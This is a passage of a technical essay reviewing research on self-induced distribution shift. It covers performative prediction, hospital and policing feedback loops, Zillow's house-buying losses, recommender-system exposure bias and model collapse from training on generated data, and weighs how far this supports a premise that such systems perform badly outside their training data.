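Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. The data that a stable model produces give its owner no reason to change it, but a different model might have produced different data and performed better on them.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Each case has a feature x that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, so when ε is positive, a higher prediction makes the event more likely. Retraining leaves the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε), unchanged. The optimal model, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), has the lowest average squared error on the outcomes it produces. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and x = +1. The stable model predicts 75%, the event happens 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The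 optimal model predicts about 83%, and the event happens about 77% of the time. Its prediction is too high, but its error is lower, at about 0.1833, because the higher prediction makes the outcomes less random.

If the population responds weakly, the stable and optimal models are close. They lie within 2Lε/γ of each other under the theorem's conditions on curvature, provided the loss changes by at most L for each unit that a data point moves. If the response is strong, there is no such guarantee, and Farina and Perdomo cite worst cases in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of all.

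A stable model can also be accurate and still do harm, as the bank's would if its interest rates pushed people into default.

### Populations with memory, and several models at once

The basic theory assumes that people respond only to the current model. Brown and colleagues let the new distribution depend on the previous one too, as when borrowers keep habits they formed under an earlier scoring rule. Their condition for convergence is stricter:

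ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

In the sales example, β/γ is 1, so ε now has to be below 0.5. Suppose sales equal 1 + ε × (last week's sales) + ε × (the forecast). The company sets its forecast to last week's sales, so the two influences add up to give θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2εθₜ, and memory doubles the effective strength of the feedback. With ε = 0.5, which led to a forecast of 2 before, the forecasts are now 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit.

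A company can wait for people to adjust to its current model before it retrains. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of borrowers, one responding to the current model and the others to older ones. When borrowers were moderately sensitive to the model, retraining once every three rounds took fewer retrainings but more time overall. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their experiments. Waiting for more data before each deployment worked better when the model's influence was strong, and deploying after every update worked better when it was weak.

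Several models can also disturb each other. Farina and Perdomo quote an earlier condition for n learners that share an environment. Each learner has its own ratio εβ/γ, and the square root of the sum of the squared ratios must be below 1. One learner with a ratio of 0.5 meets this condition, but four such learners reach exactly 1, so the guarantee no longer applies. They would not necessarily fail, but testing each system alone would not settle how they behave together.

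### The 2026 results

Two papers from 2026 weaken the link between strong influence and instability. Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how people respond, but their method produces a random mixture of models instead of a single final one. It uses any algorithm with "no regret". Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and an algorithm has no regret if this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many common methods qualify, including retraining on all the data so far when the loss is strongly convex. After T rounds, the owner picks one of the T models at random each time a prediction is needed. Farina and Perdomo prove that, on the data this mixture produces, no fixed model would beat it by more than regret/T on average, a bound that shrinks to zero as T grows. The proof works because regret bounds hold even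 against an opponent who chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so they also hold for a population that reacts to the model.

The result extends to any number of learners and, in a modified form, to populations with memory. It also avoids the need to find a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that, when the response is strong, finding one can belong to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

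The guarantee is modest, though. In the 1, 0, 1, 0 example, retraining on all past data brings the prediction close to one half, while the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1. The prediction settles, and no fixed model would do better, but it is no more accurate than a coin toss. In the hospital version, the predicted risk would stay near the cutoff for admission while the hospital alternated between admitting asthmatics and sending them home.

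Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what survives when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is a sum of two parts, a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model and a multiple of the model's own prediction. The sales formula has this form, with a stable signal of 1. Hardt adds a penalty δ for large predictions to the squared error, which changes the retraining step to

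θₜ₊₁ = (1 + εθₜ)/(1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of ε is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty produces convergence however strong the feedback is. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.4, the runaway forecast settles at 5. But actual sales are then 1 + 1.2 × 5 = 7, so the forecast is permanently too low. The comparison between products is still correct. A second product with a stable signal of 2 would have a forecast of 10 and sales of 14, and the company would correctly conclude that it sells twice as well.

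The comparison holds only if the feedback is equally strong for every product. Suppose the second product has a stable signal of 1.5 but feedback of only 0.6. Its forecast settles at 1.5/(1.4 − 0.6), or about 1.9, far below the first product's 5, although its underlying appeal is greater. Hardt's analysis covers uneven feedback and allows for this distortion. He also shows that, while conditions stay constant, two retraining steps are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, which could make it possible to build learners that correct for their own influence.

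### Hospital models

Scotland's health service uses a model called SPARRA to predict emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes its fourth version and warns of possible performative effects, because family doctors can already see the third version's scores and may act on them. If a patient stays out of hospital because a doctor responded to a high score, that patient appears to have been at low risk in the new training data.

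In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of models that predict death or acute kidney injury, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. When the simulated doctors acted on a model's warnings, some of the bad outcomes disappeared from the data. A model retrained on that data then underestimated how dangerous the warning signs were. After a single retraining, the model for deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly classes as low-risk. Acting on one model's predictions also made the other model's predictions worse, because it changed the outcomes that the other had to predict.

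This is the same problem as in the asthma example, but here the model's own success causes it. The result comes from a simulation done before 2025, which used simple classifiers and assumed rates at which doctors follow advice and treatment works. The results vary widely depending on those assumptions. The retrained models also had no information on which patients had received extra treatment because of a warning, and a hospital that recorded this could correct for some of the effect.

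Retraining works much better when the model did not cause the shift. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replays records from 2019 to 2024 and scores models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. A model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 to 0.799, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. In a similar replay for 2018 to 2023, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an average AUROC of 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. A model's predictions cannot affect the patients in a replay, so these results don't show how retraining performs under self-induced shift. They do suggest that a hospital that stopped retraining to avoid feedback would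 get worse predictions when conditions changed for other reasons.

### Predictive policing

Police departments have used software to predict where crime will occur and send patrols there. Perdomo and colleagues describe the feedback as self-negating, since patrols deter crime and make the prediction look too high. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) studied the opposite effect, in which patrols discover crime and the software treats each discovery as further evidence that the area is dangerous.

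They model this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back and sends a patrol to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. If two districts have equal crime rates and start with one ball each, the long-run split of patrols depends entirely on early luck, and every split is equally likely. If a patrol has an 11% chance of finding a crime in one district and a 10% chance in the other, the first district eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

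This result can take a very long time to appear. By a rough calculation, the number of records in the busier district here must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio between the two districts' records doubles. A department that sent every patrol to the top-ranked district would reach the same result almost at once, so the rule that turns predictions into actions matters as much as the learning.

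Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. These reports resemble Hardt's stable signal, but his theorem requires every kind of input to keep appearing in the data, and police discover no crimes in a district they don't patrol. Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled districts, which lets the software recover the true rates. The study's description of policing software is now out of date. Its central result is mathematical and shows how such a loop can arise, but not how much of any real city's patrol pattern came from one.

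### Zillow's house-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It estimated what a house would sell for, made the owner an offer, did some repairs and resold it. In November 2021 the company announced it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff, after writing down the value of its houses by roughly $300 million in one quarter.

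A popular explanation is that the offers selected the wrong houses. Suppose half of a company's estimates are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, so they are right on average. Owners know about problems such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour, and accept only the offers that are too high. The company then overpays by 5% on every house it buys. This shift is self-induced because the offers determine which houses the company buys, and a test on all houses would not reveal it. Retraining on the purchased houses could help by lowering the offers by about 5%. The company would then pay the right price for the houses it had overvalued, and the other owners would still refuse.

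The mechanism is plausible, but there is only weak public evidence that it caused the losses. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices months ahead. The timing fits his account. In spring 2021, when prices rose faster than expected, the company earned more per house than planned, and by autumn it expected to lose money on the houses it bought. Owners could refuse low offers in both periods, so selection alone doesn't explain the reversal. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported in November 2021 that managers had pushed to buy more houses and raised offers to do it. That could have made selection worse, but it was a business decision, not a failure of the model.

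To separate these causes, one would compare the houses Zillow bought with similar houses whose owners declined its offers, and check whether those it bought sold for less than its estimates even when prices were steady. Zillow lost money while using a predictive model, and self-induced selection likely contributed, but without that comparison we don't know how much.

### How much support premise 3 gets

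Premise 3 is that a system performs badly outside its training data. Research on performative prediction shows that self-induced shift can destabilise a learner, and that stronger influence makes this more likely if the learner does nothing to counter it. A system able to cause a catastrophe would presumably have great influence, so simple retraining might well fail to converge. But penalising large predictions, pausing between deployments and retaining past data can all stabilise retraining, and the system's owner can do these things without understanding how the population responds.

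Nobody can say which side of the threshold such a system would fall on. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a population responds by a fixed rule, let alone measure its sensitivity. The theorems also cover only prediction error. A system that had changed the world could forecast sales or hospital deaths badly and still write working code.

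## Feedback loops in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each visitor to a website sees. It has the same feedback loop as a hospital model that retrains on its own patients, but the loop runs faster and at a much larger scale. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has more than half a billion users and hundreds of billions of items. Large recommenders have run for years under constant retraining, so they provide the longest record of how self-induced shift affects a learner.

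### How the gap in the data arises

A large recommender first narrows the library to items worth considering, then retrieves some that might suit the user. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to click on each one, save it or watch it to the end, and the site displays the items with the best scores. Users can respond only to what they see, and their responses become training data, so the next model learns nothing new about the items that the last one left out. The data therefore have exposure bias, meaning that they cover what the system showed, which may differ greatly from what users would have liked.

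Suppose a new video would get clicks from 12% of viewers, compared with 10% for an established one. If the site shows the new video to ten people, there is a 28% chance (0.88^10) that none of them clicks. A system that ranks only by past click rate would then score the video at zero and stop showing it, so no later data could correct the mistake. The police software that never sends a patrol to a district has the same problem.

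Recommendations can cause covariate shift, by driving some users away and attracting others, and concept shift, by changing what existing users want. Exposure bias is easy to confuse with these, but it can occur even when the users and their tastes stay the same, as the records cover an increasingly skewed selection of what those users might have watched.

If clicks on a site's cookery videos halve over a year, the site may have shown fewer of them, the keen cooks may have left, or users may have lost interest in cooking. These causes can look alike in a log of clicks. Showing cookery videos to a random sample of current users would reveal whether they are still interested. If they are not, records of the same individuals over time could show whether their interests changed or whether different people now use the site.

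### Simulated users whose tastes never change

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) isolated exposure bias by simulating 100 users who never leave or change their tastes. In each round, ten new items arrive and every user picks one item. Users can judge fairly well how much they would enjoy an item, but they favour the top of the list. The simulation multiplies an item's apparent value by its rank to the power −0.8, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as good.

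The simulation compared four common methods. One recommends whatever is popular, one matches items to a user's past topics, one recommends what a user's friends chose, and one, matrix factorisation, infers hidden dimensions of taste from all users' past choices. Chaney and colleagues also included a recommender that orders items at random and an ideal one with access to every user's true tastes.

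To measure how alike users became, they paired each user with the one the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 choices each and ten in common would score 10/90, or about 11%. Since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway, they compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

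When the recommendation methods were trained only once, after 50 rounds, users' choices became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. When the methods were retrained every round on all the data so far, every method except random order made users' choices more alike than their tastes warranted. The choices kept growing more alike with further rounds, but users' enjoyment did not rise to match. The users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal tended to be the most homogenised.

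So retraining can make a recommender's results worse even when nothing about its users has changed. A company might not notice, because it usually tests a new model on clicks that the old model collected. Chaney and colleagues point out that this kind of test favours models that resemble the old one. We can't tell from the simulation how large the effect is on a real site, because the simulated users must choose something every round and can't get bored and leave.

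### When interests run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the opposite case, in which recommendations do change what a user wants. A number μ represents the user's interest in an item, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their simulation, a user who sees the item clicks on it with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

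A click changes μ by δ, and a showing without a click changes it by −δ, so the average change per showing is δ(2p − 1). If δ is positive and μ is 1, the user clicks about 73% of the time and μ rises by 0.46δ on average. If μ is −1, it falls by the same amount on average, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to get stronger.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item, μ, weakly degenerate if it repeatedly moves past any given limit, and strongly degenerate if it moves towards an extreme and never returns. They prove that, under a technical condition on the randomness, μ is weakly degenerate if the user sees the item infinitely often and there is some threshold above which μ always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. It is strongly degenerate if, in addition, each step is limited in size and the average push away from the centre stays above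 some fixed amount once μ is large.

The weak condition is slightly misleading because it is so easy to meet. It covers even an interest that nearly always drifts back to normal, because over infinite time a long enough run of luck will carry it past any limit, though that could take far longer than a human life. In the simulation, about half the items have a negative δ, so a click reduces interest, as when somebody has just bought a kettle. The paper applies its strong theorem to every item, but for these items the average push is back towards zero and only the weak theorem holds.

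When recommenders showed a user five of 100 items at a time, every one that learned from clicks soon narrowed both its selection and the user's strongest interests to about five items. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard learning methods did, and a random recommender was the slowest. Adding a little random noise to the perfectly informed recommender made the interests grow extreme sooner, because it found items whose appeal grew faster. Adding more noise slowed the process.

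It worked better to add new items steadily, so that the library grew in proportion to time. Both standard learning methods then stopped driving interests to extremes, because they kept recommending items the user had not seen. The perfectly informed recommender still drove interests to extremes, because it did not need to try new items.

The recommender in this model does not fail, which matters for the argument about catastrophe. The user changes a great deal, but in a direction that makes clicks easier to predict. At μ = 5 the user clicks more than 99% of the time. Real interests may not behave this way. Jiang and colleagues concede that nobody can observe interests directly and that their model treats each item and each user as independent of the rest.

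### Exploration and weighting

The usual repair for exposure bias is exploration, which means deliberately showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. A site can do this at random or give a bonus to items with little data. At Pinterest the bonus is

α/√(1 + β × impressions)

where impressions are the times the site has shown the item, α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. With β = 0.01, for illustration, the bonus falls to half after 300 impressions and to a tenth after 9,900. The new video with no clicks from its first ten viewers would keep nearly all of its bonus and get another chance.

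A site can also correct the data it already has. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares recommending a film to someone with giving a patient a drug, because in both cases the records are skewed towards people whom somebody expected to benefit. The paper corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which divides each observation by its propensity, the probability that it would enter the data.

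Suppose 500 horror fans would each give a film five stars and 500 other users would each give it one star, so the true average is three. The site shows the film to each fan with probability 0.8 and to each of the others with probability 0.1, and everyone who sees it rates it.

| Group | Ratings collected | Stars | Weight of each rating | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 400 | 5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 |
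| Other users | 50 | 1 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 500 |

The plain average of the 450 ratings is 4.56. The weighted average is (500 × 5 + 500 × 1)/1,000 = 3, which is correct.

Schnabel and colleagues compared two flawed sets of predictions on film ratings for which they knew all the true values. The first set predicted five stars for some one-star ratings, and the second did the same for an equal number of four-star ratings. The true average error was 0.102 for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Without weighting, the estimated errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so a company relying on them would have picked the worse set. With weighting, both estimates were right on average.

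The method fails if any propensity is zero, because weighting cannot make up for a rating that nobody could have given. A site that always shows the top-scoring items must therefore sometimes show others before it can use the method. Very small propensities also make individual estimates unreliable. If each of the 500 other users had only a 0.001 chance of seeing the film, there would be a 61% chance that none of them rated it. The basic formula, which divides the weighted total by all 1,000 users, would then give 2.5. If one of them gave it one star, that rating would count a thousand times and the estimate would be 3.5. Over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the correct value, although no single estimate would equal it.

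The site also needs to know the propensities. It can record them when it controls the randomness, but users' own choices are harder to model, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) listed how to evaluate propensities for exposure bias as an open problem. For a series of recommendations, the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2^10, or 1,024. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) therefore limits how many of these factors it multiplies, which adds some bias but makes training steadier.

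Weighting also doesn't correct for the absence of people who have left the site, and it can't show what users would have wanted if the site had never influenced them.

### Tests on live platforms

These repairs produced real but small gains on YouTube. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported live experiments, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises. Adding training data from a randomised 5% of traffic raised viewing time by 0.07%. A form of weighting adapted to showing several videos at once raised it by 0.85%, although users watched slightly fewer videos. Small propensities produce large weights, and when the researchers raised the cap on individual weights from about 20 to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

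Ordinary experiments, which split only the users into groups, may understate the value of exploration, because a good video discovered through one group is soon shown to the comparison group too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users that avoided this problem by splitting the videos as well. One group's system reserved some slots for new and little-known videos. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to these slots and had to compete with other videos. In this group, 58.5% more videos went on to collect over 1,000 further positive responses within a week than in the group without reserved slots. The increase was 53.8% for major hits, those with more than ten million responses in three months.

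Su and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test of whether a recommender's own choices make its predictions worse. They trained one model only on data from a system that explored and another only on data from a system that did not. Both models then served users in the same way, without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data was less uncertain, measured by the disagreement among five versions of it, and its users were more satisfied. The difference in satisfaction was still growing after three months. But the five versions could agree and still be wrong, and the platform estimated satisfaction partly with a model.

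Gudmundsson and colleagues found that Pinterest's ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for new items and too much for old ones, partly because the models relied heavily on an item's past clicks. The engineers randomly hid those click counts during training, which made the models rely more on the content of the images. They also set aside a pool of new items, adjusted predictions separately for different types of content, and added the bonus for rarely shown items.

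These changes, which began in 2024, together contributed to a 350% increase in impressions of new content. In long-running comparisons, engagement with items that still had little data rose by 37% on the home feed and 13% in search. The number of suppliers whose content passed a set share of engagement nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The original error was only partly self-induced, since new items have little data on any site, but the loop made it worse by keeping them from getting the impressions that would have supplied more. Gudmundsson and colleagues add that reweighting isn't enough when a model shows almost no new items.

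### Did real users change?

Outside researchers have mostly studied a different issue, whether recommendations make people more politically extreme. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, analyzed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found little sign that YouTube's recommendations were driving people to far-right videos, and viewers of such videos tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 people watched on YouTube in 2020 and what the site recommended to them. A small group, most of whom already held strong racial or gender resentment, did most of the viewing of extremist channels. They usually subscribed to these channels or followed links from other sites.

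Results from automated accounts were less reassuring. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 of them, trained them on videos of a particular political leaning and had them follow YouTube's recommendations. As they did so, a growing share of the recommendations came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation. Automated accounts have no opinions to change and click as their programmer decides, so this kind of audit can measure what a site recommends but not how the recommendations affect people.

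In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their automated accounts first copied the viewing histories of real users. Some then kept copying the user, while others followed recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing on average, especially when the real user watched many partisan videos. The researchers limit this conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so it doesn't apply to the earlier version.

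Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions by running four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they built to resemble YouTube. They slanted the recommendations to produce the narrowing that critics fear. This changed what people watched but had little detectable effect on their policy views. Because the exposure was short, the experiments could not have detected a slow effect over years.

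The largest experiments on real feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, with Meta's cooperation. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly moved some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these people had spent much less time on the platforms and seen a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and polarisation had not measurably changed. In another experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, also without a measurable effect on attitudes. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm during the first experiment to reduce unreliable news, so the people who kept the algorithmic feed did not see its usual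 version.

Two recent studies of X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms made people feel about two points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more of them made people feel colder by a similar amount.

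Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithmic one shifted some of users' political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switch measurably changed which party people identified with.

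This asymmetry makes the Meta experiments less reassuring. Turning off an algorithm after years of use shows whether its effects quickly disappear, but not whether it had any. The asymmetry is also an example of a recommender altering its own later inputs, since the accounts a person follows help determine what the system can show next.

Changes in politics may be a poor guide to the narrowing of interests that Jiang and colleagues modelled. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) examines that narrowing more directly, using TikTok users' own browsing histories. In the short term, viewing was concentrated on a few clusters of similar videos. Over six months, however, people spent only 22% of their time on their top five clusters, because the leading topics kept changing, so their interests don't seem to have locked onto five items. But the study had no comparison group without recommendations,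 so we can't tell whether people's interests changed by themselves or because of the system.

### Did the predictions get worse?

None of these studies of users measured whether the platform's predictions became less accurate, but the Meta experiments offer indirect evidence that the ranking algorithm had not collapsed. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when a newest-first list replaced it, so it was still much better at holding attention after years of training on behaviour it had influenced. It may have performed better with cleaner data, as the tests by Su and colleagues suggest for short videos.

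Recommenders influence their own data about as strongly as any system in wide use, yet the large ones have remained profitable. This counts against any version of premise 3 in which self-induced shift inevitably ruins a learner. The stable signal that Hardt describes may explain why these recommenders still work. A video's quality affects how long people watch it regardless of what the site predicted, so a retrained model can still learn something besides the site's own influence.

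The survival of recommender systems is weaker evidence about systems that nobody maintains, because people stepped in to correct the recommenders. At Pinterest, engineers traced where new items were dropping out, found that the bottleneck had moved from one stage to another, and redesigned the models in response. YouTube and Facebook changed their algorithms when the results became embarrassing or dangerous. We also hear mainly about platforms that lasted, and a site whose recommendations slowly drove people away might close without anyone publishing the reason.

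Much of the maintenance, however, is automatic once somebody has built it. A bonus for rarely shown items keeps working without an engineer, and a capable system could in principle add one itself. To learn how much the engineers matter, a company would have to let one recommender retrain for a year or more without exploration or repairs, alongside a maintained copy with separate users and data. Su and colleagues' comparison lasted only three months and tested only exploration. By the end, the model without exploratory data was falling further behind but still serving users.

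## Training on the output of earlier models

Generative models, which produce text or images, affect their own training data more directly than recommenders do. People publish a language model's output on the web, and developers later collect it with other text to train new models. If each model copies some of its predecessors' mistakes and adds its own, quality could decline from one generation to the next.

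Researchers call this decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes two stages. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. Because every company's models also learn from other companies' output, the shift is self-induced mainly for the population of models as a whole.

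### Fifty samples at a time

The simplest example starts with a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a variance of 1. Each model consists of a mean and a variance. The first model fits 50 samples from this distribution by maximum likelihood, which means its mean and variance are the ones that make those samples most probable. Each later model fits 50 new samples in the same way, drawn only from the model before it.

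The fitted variance tends to be slightly too low because it is calculated around the samples' own average, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With n samples, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n of the previous model's variance. For n = 50, the expected variance falls by 2% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.98^100, or about 13%, of the original.

A few lucky runs pull the average up, so most runs keep less variance than this. By a standard approximation, the median run retains only about 2%. Correcting the 2% bias keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median run still falls to about 13% after 100 generations, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero with probability 1. Variance falls because random errors multiply across generations, so a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves 96%.

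A second example shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose 1% of documents concern some obscure topic, and a model learns how common each topic is from 50 documents. The chance that none of them covers the topic is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If none does, a model that copies the observed frequencies will never write about it, and neither will models trained only on its output. A topic that makes up 20% of documents has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of vanishing in one generation.

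Larger samples slow the process. With a million samples per generation, the bell curve's expected variance would fall by about 0.01% over 100 generations. But something that appears once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from a new sample of the same size, however large the dataset is. Language models don't just copy frequencies, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how fast it works on the web.

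### The *Nature* experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, using a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity from 115 to 34.

The researchers made the next generation's data by cutting the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and having the model continue each block for another 64. The resulting artificial dataset was as large as the original. They trained a new model on it, used that model to make another dataset, and so on. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

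Models trained with none of the original articles still learned part of the task but lost performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when a random 10% of the original data was mixed in at every generation. Later generations lost variety, writing more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also picked up new errors, writing some text that the first model would hardly ever have produced.

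Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about architecture that dated one church to both the 18th and the late 19th century. The ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition like this is common in small language models, so the researchers tried penalising it. Perplexity doubled, which suggests that repetition was not the underlying cause of the decline.

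The researchers probably sped up the loss of variety by generating text with beam search, which compares several candidate continuations and favours the most probable. This filters out unusual text even before any retraining.

### Replacing data or adding to them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that existing data stays on the web after a model is trained. They compared replacing the previous dataset with each generation's synthetic data to adding the synthetic data to a growing pool that still contained the original data.

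"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Test error rose at every model size when each model's output replaced the earlier training data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. Models that generate the shapes of drug molecules gave a similar result over eight rounds of training.

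The growing size of the accumulated pool might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the data with increasingly large synthetic datasets, matched in size to the pool. Performance still declined, though more slowly.

Their mathematical model is linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of d inputs. Each generation adds T examples whose outcomes contain random noise of variance σ². With replacement, the expected error after n generations is

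σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

When data accumulates, the factor of n in the error becomes 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². The examples from generation i make up only 1/i of the pool, so their noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much as it would if they were the whole pool, and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
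|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) shows that the same limit holds for a large family of standard statistical models when datasets are large. It holds even though the original data's share of the pool, which is 1/G after G generations, shrinks towards zero.

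These findings are compatible with the *Nature* paper, as the bell curve example shows. If every generation keeps all earlier samples and adds 50 new ones, the expected variance at generation i falls by a fraction 1/(50i²), instead of the 1/50 lost when new samples replace the old. Even after infinitely many generations, about 97% of the original variance remains, compared with 13% after 100 generations of replacement. Both research groups found deterioration under replacement, and the *Nature* experiment that retained 10% of the real articles had already suggested that keeping earlier data helps.

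When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on 200,000 photographs of faces, however, the error kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories disappeared. This loss fits Shumailov and colleagues' definition of early collapse, even though people cite the experiment as evidence against collapse.

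If the pool grows faster than the computing budget, a developer can train each model on only a sample of it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that test error appears to stabilise in this case too, but that nobody had yet proved it.

### What counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation paper, reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some researchers use the term for any increase in error compared with training on real data, others for error that grows without limit, and others for the loss of rare cases. One team found that a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

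*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming result, but uses a different definition of collapse. It found that when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. Similarly, if the true value of an average is 10 but 1% of the data comes from a faulty source that averages 12, the estimate approaches 10.02 instead of 10, however much data is added in those proportions. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' model, by contrast, the synthetic data gets better as datasets grow, because better-trained models produce it.

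Both results can hold, but the 1% figure is less serious than it sounds. It shows only that the error has a floor, which could be low, and an error of 0.02 may not matter. The floor may also depend on how the developer uses the data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same kind of floor when training mixes real and synthetic data, and shows that a simple two-stage procedure removes it.

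Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as data accumulate. In the copied-frequencies example, the expected number of generations before only one item remains is proportional to the dataset's size times a measure of its variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But they expect some rare cases to disappear, and say nobody knows how many or how quickly. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little written material may suffer earlier and more severely.

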